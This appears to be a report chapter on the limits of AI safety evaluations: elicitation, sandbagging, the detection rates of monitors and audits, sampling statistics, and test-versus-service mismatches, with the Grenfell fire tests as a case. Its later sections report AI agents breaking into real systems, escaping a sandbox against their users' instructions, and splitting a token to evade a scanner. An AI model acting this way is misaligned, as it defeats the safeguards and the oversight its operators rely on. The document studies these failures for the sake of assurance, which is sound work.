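Some safety claims concern ability. A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it can't carry out a certain kind of attack, and cite its failed attempts as evidence. But the model might have failed because of a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, too few attempts or a refusal. Unless evaluators rule out these causes, nearly every model will pass the safety test, including dangerous ones. They can do this by improving the prompts, supplying tools, allowing repeated attempts or training the model further, a process called elicitation.

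Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) shows what a developer can learn from elicitation and the limits of the method. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic developed and had released only to selected customers. Anthropic needed to know whether the model could do harm undetected, partly because a model with that ability could also hide its faults from testers. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model gets a secret side task alongside its ordinary work. On runs with long written reasoning, it completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models.

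To find out whether 3.8% was an underestimate, Anthropic searched for prompts that would raise the score and found no significant improvement. It also tested a version of the model that it had trained to refuse less, which did slightly worse. These checks make it unlikely that a poor prompt or reluctance explains the low score. But Anthropic says it can't rule out sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, because it did not train the model on the task itself.

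More elicitation isn't always better. Anthropic believes that training the model by directly rewarding it for escaping detection would produce unrealistically high scores, since the model would be learning a skill it may not otherwise have. The test may also be harder than real life in one respect, because the secret instructions are in the prompt, where the model can easily reveal them by accident. A model with a hidden aim of its own would have no such text in its prompt. The 3.8% figure could therefore be too low or too high, and Anthropic claims only "moderate confidence" in its conclusions from these tests.

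### Failures that the scoring misses

A system can also fail during a test without anyone noticing. For example, an unsafe refund agent might make three unauthorised refunds. If graders have a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that they miss all three is about one in 8,000. If they have a 50% chance, it is one in eight. Both figures assume that the graders' mistakes are unrelated. If all three refunds are overpayments and the graders never check amounts, the agent will pass every time.

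Automatic scoring is more likely to miss unsafe behavior when the answers are complicated. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program checks whether the reply is identical to the expected answer. That works for an answer like "42", but it is little use for judging whether an agent misled a customer before issuing the correct refund.

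Anthropic had a serious case of this in 2026. Claude models took part in cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic regularly runs these tests before releasing a model, so the behaviour was already in the transcripts. The company identified three incidents by reviewing roughly 141,000 transcripts, and described them on 30 July. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January.

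It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which an automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four serious incidents and no others. Finding those four again is mildly reassuring because it shows that the wider search can detect incidents of this kind, although its designers already knew what such incidents looked like.

### Planting known faults

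The refund company can estimate how often its graders miss unauthorised refunds. It can add 20 doctored conversations, each containing an unauthorised refund, to the conversations being graded and count how many the graders catch. If they catch 15, the estimated detection rate is 75%. With only 20 conversations the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%.

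This measures the graders, but the customers, tools and test cases need checking too. To check them, the company has to build some deliberately faulty agents and put each through the whole test. One might give in when a customer asks for the third time, and another might lose track of the order after several database queries. The share that pass estimates P(pass | unsafe), the figure that decided the result in the worked example. The company should also run agents it has good reason to trust, because a test that fails every agent would also catch all the faulty ones. GS Yuasa could have tested its scanner in much the same way, by putting a few deliberately wrinkled cells through it.

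Anthropic has tested the automated monitors that watch its models at work. In one check, it had a model write samples of reasoning as though it had harmful aims. The monitor flagged 72% of these samples and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. If the ordinary traffic was harmless, a flag is about 60 times as likely on a harmful sample as on a harmless one, so it is strong evidence of harmful reasoning. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of safety, because it is only about 3.5 times as likely on a harmless sample (98.8%) as on a harmful one (28%).

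A detection rate also applies only to the kind of fault that somebody planted. A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to get past another of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor caught most of the weaker approaches but almost none of the attempts that used the best one. Real faults may resemble the planted ones, or they may be of a kind nobody thought of. Planting faults can show that a test is bad, but a high detection rate gives less assurance than the percentage suggests.

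### Auditing games

An auditing game applies the same idea to a model's alignment. Researchers give a model a hidden flaw, usually through training, and investigators then try to find it. Researchers call the flawed model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

Anthropic describes several such exercises in its update on Mythos Preview. In the earliest, researchers made a small Claude model subtly misaligned and took great care to make the problem hard to diagnose, but human investigators found and explained it. In another, researchers used written instructions to make a model behave oddly, and an automated auditor working without human help identified the behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. One of the three it missed was passive sandbagging on research, one of the risks Anthropic worries about.

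A further exercise used four models that had become misaligned through realistic variations on Anthropic's own training. The automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than ordinary versions, and a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in each. The review also found milder problems in all four ordinary versions, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them. Later, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to undermine the company, but not to hide what they were doing, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones.

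In the most recent exercise, the audit failed to detect that the model put bugs into code, because the model did so only in circumstances the audit did not reproduce. Anthropic's monitoring of models at work did detect the behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data that had produced it. The company also points out that its staff were not using models in a way that would trigger the flaw, so a real model with the same flaw would have done no harm unless that use changed. This is a fair defence of the model's current use, but the clean audit would have stopped being reassuring as soon as someone introduced a tool that triggered the behaviour.

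Anthropic says that auditing succeeded in every exercise before the latest, but this generously counts 7 out of 10 as a success. Across all the exercises, audits caught 15 of 19 flawed models, or 79%. That isn't a reliable detection rate, because the investigators used different methods on different models, most of them much less capable than Mythos Preview. Researchers also worked extensively to make the flaw hard to find in only one of the major exercises. The results show that audits can find some serious hidden flaws and miss at least one plausible kind, but not how often an audit would catch the sort of flaw that a new model might acquire by accident.

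### Pan's argument and Anthropic's assessment

Before releasing a model, developers carry out an alignment assessment to look for behaviour such as deception or sabotage. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argued in July 2026 that the detection rate of these assessments is weakly established. If she is right, P(pass | unsafe) is largely unknown for one of the most important tests a developer runs. In the worked example, a pass reduced the chance that a system was unsafe from 10% to 1.2% with a detection rate of 90%, but would reduce it only to 8.6% with a rate of 20%. The actual rate may be high, but an assurer who can't tell whether it is 20% or 90% doesn't know how much a pass reduces the chance that the system is unsafe.

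Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview is a good test of the argument because the company has published much of its reasoning. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, but saw no sign of consistent harmful goals. It sees three possible explanations for this: the model has no further dangerous tendencies, it hid them, or the assessment never brought them out clearly enough to notice. Anthropic thinks hiding is unlikely because the model did poorly on tests of keeping secrets and acting undetected. It admits that the assessment may not have brought out every dangerous tendency, but relies on records of the model's everyday work inside the company, which probably included opportunities for every kind of harm Anthropic was considering.

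On that basis, Anthropic has "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Some of its confidence predates the assessment, because earlier Claude models had shown no dangerous hidden goals. Some also rests on other tests, including secret-keeping tests whose results suggest the model couldn't fool the audit. But Anthropic says those tests don't closely match the tasks it cares about and that it can't rule out sandbagging on them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested could tell its scenarios from real use when prompted, which is another reason not to assume a high detection rate.

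The record of everyday use is stronger evidence, and it had already revealed behaviours that an earlier check missed. Anthropic put the model through a 24-hour alignment review before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the American think tank IST, the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A day was too short to test the long tasks in which they appeared.

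Despite the phrase "very low", Anthropic and Pan both accept that a clean assessment could have missed a problem, and neither has a reliable figure for how likely that is. Anthropic gives no overall detection rate for its assessment. It says the assessment may miss behaviour that occurs rarely, or not at all, during audits and internal use, and it expects flaws with a narrow trigger to be especially hard to catch. Anthropic and Pan disagree about whether experience with earlier models and a period of everyday use can justify moderate confidence without a reliable detection rate. Moderate confidence seems reasonable for the limited, monitored use that Mythos Preview had at the time, but the audit results would give a reader who began with a much gloomier view of the model little reason to change her mind.

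The cybersecurity incidents have since strengthened Pan's case, although they involved other Claude models. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried an exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. It has now built one, in which Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time. The new exercise can evidently detect this kind of failure, since a model known to be prone to it usually fails the exercise, but Anthropic designed the exercise after seeing the failure.

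## Whether the tested cases match the mix met in use

Claude Mythos 5's 80% failure rate in Anthropic's new exercise doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary work, because Anthropic designed the exercise to provoke the failure. How often a system fails in use depends on how often each kind of case comes up, and a test made only of hard cases doesn't measure that.

### Which claims need a representative sample

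A claim about how often something happens needs a representative sample, with cases in the same proportions as in use. "The agent makes an unauthorised refund in fewer than one conversation in 3,000" is such a claim. "No customer can talk the agent into an unauthorised refund of more than $500" is a claim about the worst case, so it needs adversarial tests, in which skilled people try hard to make the agent fail. Conversations with ten thousand ordinary customers could support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, because those customers might include nobody with the skill or motive to make the agent fail.

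To support a claim that a model can't do something, testers need to try to get the model to do it, which is called elicitation. If no customer in 10,000 conversations asks the refund agent for another customer's address, the logs contain no evidence about whether the agent could find one.

People also make the opposite mistake and use hard cases to forecast rates. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared these with a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, to which the new model wrote fresh replies. The paper tested which method better predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. Among types whose rate then changed by a factor of at least 1.5,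 the representative sample got the direction right 92% of the time, while Challenging Prompts got it right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

That comparison covers only nine categories of disallowed content over a few releases, and the researchers were testing their own company's method. The result is still plausible, since a new model can improve on the prompts its predecessor failed while getting worse on prompts that nobody collected. Williams and colleagues still want to keep the hard tests, because a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a representative sample of 1 million.

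A company can run both kinds of test but should count them separately. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), written for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood advise leaving hand-picked cases out of any estimate of reliability. As a cautious alternative, they suggest including only the hand-picked cases that fail. If the refund team adds 500 tricky conversations of its own and the agent handles them all, the estimate of the failure rate is still based on 10,000 cases.

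### Building an operational profile

To take a representative sample, testers need to know the mix of cases met in use. John Musa, who worked on software reliability at Bell Labs, described this mix with operational profiles, which list the kinds of use and their probabilities. In a telephone example from Musa (1999), answered voice calls without a pager have a probability of 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17, and fax calls 0.15. A tester would match these proportions, so 18% of the test calls would be answered voice calls without a pager.

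Strigini and Littlewood begin by deciding what counts as one test run. If successive inputs depend on each other, a run has to cover the whole sequence. For the refund agent, that means a complete conversation, because a customer's fourth message depends on how the agent answered the third. The testers then list everything that can vary between runs, including less obvious things such as timing and computer load. They divide the runs into modes of operation or groups of users, and estimate how often each occurs.

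The hardest step is getting the combinations of characteristics right. Strigini and Littlewood describe a hospital program whose patients are 45% male and 10% pregnant. A tester who chose sex and pregnancy independently would make 4.5% of the test patients pregnant men. In the refund case, suppose 10% of conversations are long and 5% of customers are hostile. Choosing these independently would make one test conversation in 200 both long and hostile. If most hostile customers also argue at length, the true share could be eight times that, and the test would include too few of the cases most likely to cause trouble.

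Past records are the obvious source for these numbers. The refund company could count its human staff's conversations from last year, but customers may write differently to a machine. Strigini and Littlewood warn that forecasts of how people will use a new system are often wrong, because users find unforeseen uses for it. They also point out that an average profile may describe no actual user. The same agent could work much worse for a shop whose customers mostly return expensive electronics than for one that sells socks.

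Musa estimated that building a profile took between a week and a year of one person's time. The average was about two months for a project with ten developers, 100,000 lines of code and an 18-month schedule. On one system he found that 20% of the operations made up 90% of the use, and 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. Testing common operations first is therefore an efficient way to improve a product. But rare operations whose failure would be severe may need stricter targets and more tests than their share of use would suggest.

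### What a run without failures shows

Suppose testers run n independent cases from a representative sample and see no failures. If the true chance of failure in each case is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

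p ≈ 3/n

For the refund agent, if the true rate were 0.03% (3/10,000) or higher, a team would see 10,000 clean cases at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.03% also depends on what the assurer believed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

If a system passes n tests without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. Testers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the computer-based system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, to support a claim that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. With no failures, the 99% limit would be 4.6/5,000, or about 0.09%, just below the 0.1% target.

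*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, attaches to this calculation. The test cases must follow the same distribution as real demands. The runs must be independent, the testers must be able to detect every failure, and there must be more than 100 runs and no failures. A reactor protection system meets the independence condition fairly easily, since operators reset it after each shutdown. Its testers can recognize a failure because they know that each simulated emergency should trip the reactor.

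The refund agent meets these conditions less well. If the team made its 10,000 conversations by changing names and order numbers in 50 scripts, it has far fewer than 10,000 independent cases. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a conservative bound. Missed detections are easier to allow for. If graders catch only three-quarters of unauthorised refunds and miss the rest at random, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.04%.

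Small test runs can still catch faults quickly. The digital bank Nubank screens new versions of its customer-service agent on batches of 100 simulated conversations, which take less than ten minutes, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). The screen has caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. A batch of 100 with no failures would only put the failure rate below about 3%, even if the simulated customers matched the real ones. Nubank combines the simulations with live evaluation before it decides what to deploy.

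### The refund agent's bound

The 0.03% figure assumes that the test mix matches the real one. For the refund agent it does not:

| | Short conversations | Long conversations with several tools |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 9,900 | 100 |
| Share of testing | 99% | 1% |
| Share of real use | 90% | 10% |
| Share of use ÷ share of testing | 0.91 | 10 |

With no failures in 100 long test conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in such conversations is about 3%. Long conversations make up 10% of use, so they alone could produce unauthorised refunds in up to 0.30% of all conversations (10% × 3%). This is ten times the 0.03% bound obtained by pooling all 10,000 results.

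The agent could also fail in short conversations, but allowing for that does not raise the 0.30% bound. The bound is the highest failure rate in use that an agent could have while still having a 5% chance of passing every case. Such an agent could have only about three expected failures across the whole test. If all three are in the long cases, the failure rate in use is 0.30%. If all three are in the short cases, it is 90% × 3/9,900, or about 0.03%. Any split between the two gives a rate in between.

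Under Bishop and Povyakalo's general rule, the assurer divides each case type's share of use by its share of testing, then multiplies the 3/n bound by the largest ratio. The largest ratio here is 10, so the evidence supports no lower a bound than 1,000 tests that match use, 900 short and 100 long. The other 9,000 short conversations don't lower the bound. Unless the two mixes match, at least one type has a ratio above 1, so for a given number of clean tests the matching mix gives the lowest bound.

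The rule relies on the same conditions as 3/n, except that the mix doesn't have to match. It also assumes that each case belongs to exactly one type, that the company knows each type's share of use, and that an agent fails as often on a type in service as it would in the test. Long test conversations with patient, articulate customers could violate that last assumption. At 95% confidence, the worst-covered type also needs at least three tests, and if it has only a few, the rule's bound is higher than necessary. In Bishop and Povyakalo's worked example, a type with six of the 3,000 tests makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%. The rule gives a bound of 5.1%, while an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Both are far above the 0.1% that the testers could have claimed if the mix had matched.

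A small number of extra tests of the neglected type can remedy this. In the same example, 300 more tests of that type bring the bound down from 4.0% to 0.22%. The refund company would need 900 more long conversations, all without failures, to bring its bound back to 0.03%, or 90,000 more tests if still only 1% of them were long conversations.

### Reweighting results by type

When a test does produce failures, the company can correct for a poor mix by weighting each type's failure rate by its share of use. Suppose graders had found unauthorised refunds in 10 of the 9,900 short conversations and 2 of the 100 long ones. The pooled rate is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. If 90% of conversations in use are short and 10% are long, the reweighted rate is 90% × 0.10% plus 10% × 2%, or 0.29%.

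A company can test a different mix of cases from the one met in use if it keeps the results for each type separate. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, similarly allows test data to have a different mix so that it represents "the items of concern", though it recommends that training data have the same types of case as real use, in the same densities. A team that expects more failures in long conversations might test many of them, then weight the results by how common long conversations are in use. A second company with the same agent could apply its own weights to the first company's results, provided that the failure rate within each type is the same for both companies' customers.

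Reweighting corrects the proportions but adds no information. The 2% rate for long conversations is based on two failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Those conversations could therefore add between 0.02 and 0.7 percentage points to the overall rate. If testing finds no failures, reweighting gives an overall rate of zero whatever the weights, so the company has to use the upper bound on the failure rate instead.

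Reweighting can't help with a type of case that nobody tested, because there is no failure rate to weight. If the team had tested no long conversations, the results couldn't rule out an unauthorised refund in every one of them, and the bound on the overall rate would be just over 10%. An engineer may have good reasons to think the agent would do much better than that, but those reasons would have to come from outside this test. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on assuring systems that use machine learning, therefore calls for evidence on every defined operating scenario.

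The types can also be too broad. If long conversations about damaged goods go well and long conversations about lost parcels go badly, a single rate for long conversations depends on how many of each the team happened to test. The company could keep dividing its cases, but each division leaves fewer tests per type. Strigini and Littlewood recommend concentrating on the differences that engineers think affect failure. This is sensible, but it depends on the engineers knowing which differences matter.

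### Failures too rare to test for

The bound is 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many tests. This is manageable when a company can tolerate one failure in 3,000. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines much stricter targets, such as the requirement for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in critical aircraft systems. Fleet size helps justify this target, because even if a system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

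They ask what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their model, the chance that it survives another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have seen a billion already, which is about 114,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, this would still take about 114 years.

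An observer with stronger prior beliefs could need less testing, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure, and can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe that figure before the test starts. A good record with earlier products doesn't make up for the limited testing either. If a development method met its target on all ten earlier products, an observer who began with no opinion should give it an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of succeeding on the next. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

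Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the common faults show up first. In one command and control system, testers needed 6,380 seconds of running time to reach an estimated average of 289 seconds between failures, or 22 times that average. By the time the average reached 1,054 seconds, the total running time was 70 times the average. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

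Faster computers have not removed the difficulty since their paper appeared in 1993. A team can now run far more simulated tests, but only tests that represent real use count in the calculation. Strigini and Littlewood point out that a small error in the test mix hardly matters to a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000, but could invalidate a claim of one in a million. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing to validate software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

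The same arithmetic applies to self-driving vehicles. To claim with 95% confidence that its cars crash less than once per 10 million miles, a manufacturer would need about 30 million crash-free miles. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day could cover that distance in 300 days, but the miles would support the claim only if the roads and weather matched those its customers drive in and the software stayed the same. Strigini and Littlewood say some nuclear engineers take the strictest view, that any change makes a new program and the count starts again.

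*Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) uses a model in which each trip has the same independent chance of a mishap. If the mix of trips stays the same, this can be a fair description even though some trips are harder than others. They think assessment is easier for vehicles that do limited tasks in protected places, such as a heavy truck in an open mine. Such a truck may still have to be extremely safe, but its surroundings are simpler and its makers are under less pressure to keep changing it.

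Testing can still rule out systems that are badly unreliable. A timing fault that delayed the first space shuttle launch had a more than 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on any mission, and 300 realistic tests would very probably have exposed it. For much rarer failures, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that people don't have to rely on it so heavily. The refund company can't show by testing that its agent will never pay out a million dollars by mistake, but it can cap payments in a separate system that the agent can't change.

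### How the mix shifts after release

An operational profile describes use at a particular time. Williams and colleagues list several things that can change it, including world events, seasons, new applications and new tools. The refund agent will handle more requests to return unwanted gifts in January, and a courier strike could double the number of lost parcels in a week.

Williams and colleagues found that changes in the mix of conversations did limited harm to predictions in their own data. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own period in service and from the period of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, so that they could separate the effect of the older mix from errors caused by differences between the test environment and real service. With a perfect test environment, their largest error in predicting any type of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest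 actual error was a factor of 21, mostly because of the environment. However, these were successive models doing much the same job, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work if a new model could do substantially new things.

Strigini and Littlewood note that adding a feature to a program can lead people to use some of its existing features more and others less. An engineer who has carefully tested an unchanged function may therefore have the wrong estimate of the product's failure rate. If the refund company also lets its agent offer store credit, customers who would have accepted a refusal may stay to negotiate, turning short conversations into long ones.

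An agent can change how people use it even without new features. If it handles complicated refunds well, customers will bring it more of them, and managers may stop sending such cases to human staff. If it gives in when a customer asks for the third time, people will tell each other to ask three times. Both changes affect the share of long conversations, which the company can correct for by reweighting the test results. But the second also changes what happens in those conversations, so the failure rate from the original test may no longer apply.

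If long conversations rose from 10% of use to 20%, the bound from the original test would double to 0.60%, even if the agent hadn't changed. The company could prepare for this by testing more long conversations than it expects to need. With 2,000 clean long conversations, plus the 9,900 clean short ones it already has, it could keep the bound at 0.03% for any share of long conversations up to 20%. Strigini and Littlewood also advise collecting data on actual use and comparing it with the profile used in testing. For the refund agent, the company could simply count the long conversations each week.

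## Whether the system, its surroundings and its users match those in service

The refund company's 0.03% bound holds only if its agent fails as often on each type of case in service as it did in the test. The team would calculate the same bound even if it had run its 900 extra long conversations on last month's model or stopped each one after ten messages. An assurer therefore has to compare the tested system, its surroundings and its users with those in service.

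### The Celotex fire test

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. It spread fast mainly because the building's outer panels had cores of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The foam insulation behind the panels, most of it a Celotex product called RS5000, also contributed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) reconstructs how Celotex tested RS5000 and sold it for tall buildings.

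RS5000 is a combustible insulation. Official guidance allowed such insulation on buildings more than 18 metres high if the wall containing it passed a large fire test, BS 8414. Testers build a section of the wall on a rig, set a fire at its base, and measure how hot the wall gets and how far the flames travel. A pass covers only that particular combination of frame, insulation, fire barriers and panels, not the insulation on its own.

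Celotex made its first attempt on 14 February 2014 at BRE, a British building research and testing company. The wall had 100 mm of insulation behind 8 mm fibre cement panels. After 26 minutes flames came over the top of the rig, and BRE stopped the test and recorded a failure.

For the second attempt, on 2 May, Celotex used 12 mm panels and narrowed the gaps between them. It also added 6 mm boards of non-combustible magnesium oxide at the top of the rig, where the flames had escaped, and level with a set of temperature sensors, where a reading above 600°C would have meant another failure. Celotex covered these boards with thinner 8 mm panels to keep the surface level. Those panels were a different colour, so the finished rig had a red band across it. This time the wall passed. The inquiry concluded that Celotex had manipulated the design to get that result, and a Celotex manager admitted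 that mentioning the boards would have shown the tested wall to be entirely unrepresentative of a commercial one.

BRE left the boards and the thinner panels out of its written description. The inquiry found that the BRE officer in charge knew about the boards and omitted them deliberately, which he denied. A photograph showing the boards stayed in the 32-page test report, although Celotex had asked BRE to remove it. Two BRE reviewers approved the report without asking what the white layer in the photograph was. BRE also issued a 12-page classification report with no photographs. Celotex shortened that report for its customers and removed the diagrams, so customers could not tell that anything was missing.

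Celotex launched RS5000 in August 2014 as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height". In one of its guides, it warned readers that the classification covered only the system as tested and told them to check that this matched their intended use. But the list of components that followed left out the tested system's magnesium oxide boards, so a builder who followed it exactly would have built a wall that nobody had tested.

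People who relied on the test drew much broader conclusions from it. LABC, which represents the building control departments of local councils, drafted a certificate for RS5000 before it had seen the classification report, using wording supplied by Celotex. LABC's assessor later asked whether the certificate should be limited to the tested system. The manager of the scheme agreed, but remarked that the construction was relatively standard. He later accepted that he had no basis for saying this. The certificate LABC issued implied general approval for tall buildings. Celotex sent the certificate and the abridged report to Harley Facades, the cladding subcontractor at Grenfell Tower. According to the trade magazine Building, Harley has said that Celotex assured it that RS5000 was suitable.

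The National House Building Council (NHBC), which insures and inspects new homes, was harder to persuade. It did not discover that Celotex had concealed the boards and the failed first test. But it compared the wall in the report with walls that builders put up, and doubted that anyone would use such large, thick panels with such small gaps. By January 2015 Celotex had learned that NHBC would not accept the fire data, because they did not represent a true test of the product in all its applications.

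Even an accurate description would not have justified using RS5000 at Grenfell Tower, because the panels in front of it there were aluminium and polyethylene, not fibre cement as in the test. In 2015 Celotex asked the consultants Exova to judge whether four other types of wall would pass, without testing them. Exova relied on BRE's incomplete description and thought that three would pass, but it was not certain about the wall with aluminium panels.

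Celotex has since acknowledged that the wall it tested differed from the one described in the test report, and says its current management had not known. Few mismatches between test and use involve this much concealment. A team can create the same mismatch without intending to deceive anyone if someone adds a component to get a troublesome test to run and nobody records it.

### What can differ in an AI system

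Like a wall on a rig, an AI product is an assembly of parts, and a test result belongs to the whole assembly. The parts most likely to change between test and launch are the model itself, its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives it), its tools, its permissions and the safeguards around it. The refund agent's version of each might look like this:

| Part | In the test | In service | Possible effect |
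|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Last month's | This month's | Better or worse, in ways nobody has measured |
| System prompt | The refund policy | The policy, plus a request to keep customers happy | The agent gives in more readily |
| Tools | A mock payment system that always responds | A real one that sometimes times out | The agent retries and pays twice |
| Permissions | Refunds up to $100 | Refunds up to $1,000 | The same mistake costs more |
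| Safeguards | A filter blocks payments outside the policy | No filter | Mistakes the filter was stopping now reach the bank |

The last row is closest to the Celotex case. If a filter in the test environment blocked every forbidden payment, the clean result may be due to the filter, and the agent may have been trying to overpay throughout. This does no harm if the company launches with the same filter. But if it launches without the filter, it has accidentally done what Celotex did with its magnesium oxide boards, and tested with a protection that is missing in service.

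Whether testers should switch safeguards on or off depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A test of what customers will experience needs the safeguards that customers will have. If testers want to know what the agent might do if a safeguard failed, they need to switch that safeguard off, and the result will overstate the danger in normal use. A company may well want both results, but it can't use one in place of the other.

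How testers reach a model matters for the same reason. Many researchers use an API, which lets their own software send messages directly to the model. Chatbot users reach the model through a product with its own instructions and filters. In guidance on designing evaluations, Anthropic advises against testing through the API to measure risk in a consumer chatbot, and against testing a chatbot to measure risks that arise in technical work with a coding tool.

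### Singapore's tests of whole applications

Singapore has tried testing the finished product instead of the model inside it. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, began its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations using language models in their products with 16 specialist testing firms. The products had to be in use or intended for use, and the testers had to be external and test the whole application. The foundation said it focused on whole applications because how much error people can tolerate depends on what the application is for, and because connecting a model to existing databases and procedures creates new places for things to go wrong.

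Changi General Hospital had an application that summarised patients' medical reports and recommended how often to check on them. As well as the obvious test of comparing its final output with a doctor's, the testing firm Softserve checked the facts that the model had extracted from the reports. It then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what recommendation should have followed. These two extra checks help to find the cause of a poor summary. They also guard against a misleading average. A score that weights every fact equally could rate a summary highly even if it gave the wrong number of polyps from a colonoscopy, and that error could make the summary useless to the doctor.

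Testers seldom used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for offensive or unsafe content. Most had to create their own test cases, and 13 of the 17 projects reported difficulty finding or generating suitable ones. Most ran only a few hundred cases. In a guest article in the foundation's report, the co-founder of one testing firm says it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. The correct figure is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

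The foundation's pilot shows that outsiders can test whole applications in a few weeks, and what obstacles they face. But because the foundation deliberately did not ask for the test results, the pilot does not measure how often such a test finds a danger that a test of the model alone would miss. The argument for testing the whole application is still persuasive, because a model test cannot reveal a fault in a database the model has never been connected to.

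### Tests that end too early

Grenfell Tower's smoke ventilation system also had dampers whose test was too short for their job. Dampers are motorised flaps that open to let smoke into a shaft and close to keep it out of the other floors. The same system ventilated the building every day, so the dampers would open and close many times a week. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry explains that dampers for this use must go through 10,200 cycles of opening and closing before their fire test. The manufacturer's brochure named a standard for dampers that close once and stay closed, which requires only 50 cycles. At ten cycles a week, 50 cycles would represent five weeks of use and 10,200 almost 20 years.

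The manufacturer had also asked the laboratory to begin the fire test with the damper closed, although the standard requires it to start open. Even so, the damper immediately exceeded the limit on smoke leakage. The inquiry could not tell whether these dampers let more smoke into the lobbies on the night of the fire than suitable ones would have.

AI agents now do jobs that last for hours or days, but their tests do not always reflect this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company let some of its staff use under monitoring. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it also behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company suspended access.

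In one incident at OpenAI, an agent working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible found a significant improvement. Its users had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The agent was running in a sandbox, an environment meant to block access to outside systems. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. If OpenAI had stopped the run after half an hour, the log would have shown an agent that stayed in its sandbox.

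In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the whole string was never exposed to the scanner. It stated in its reasoning that this was to get around the scanner. OpenAI argues that each step could pass a control that checks one action at a time.

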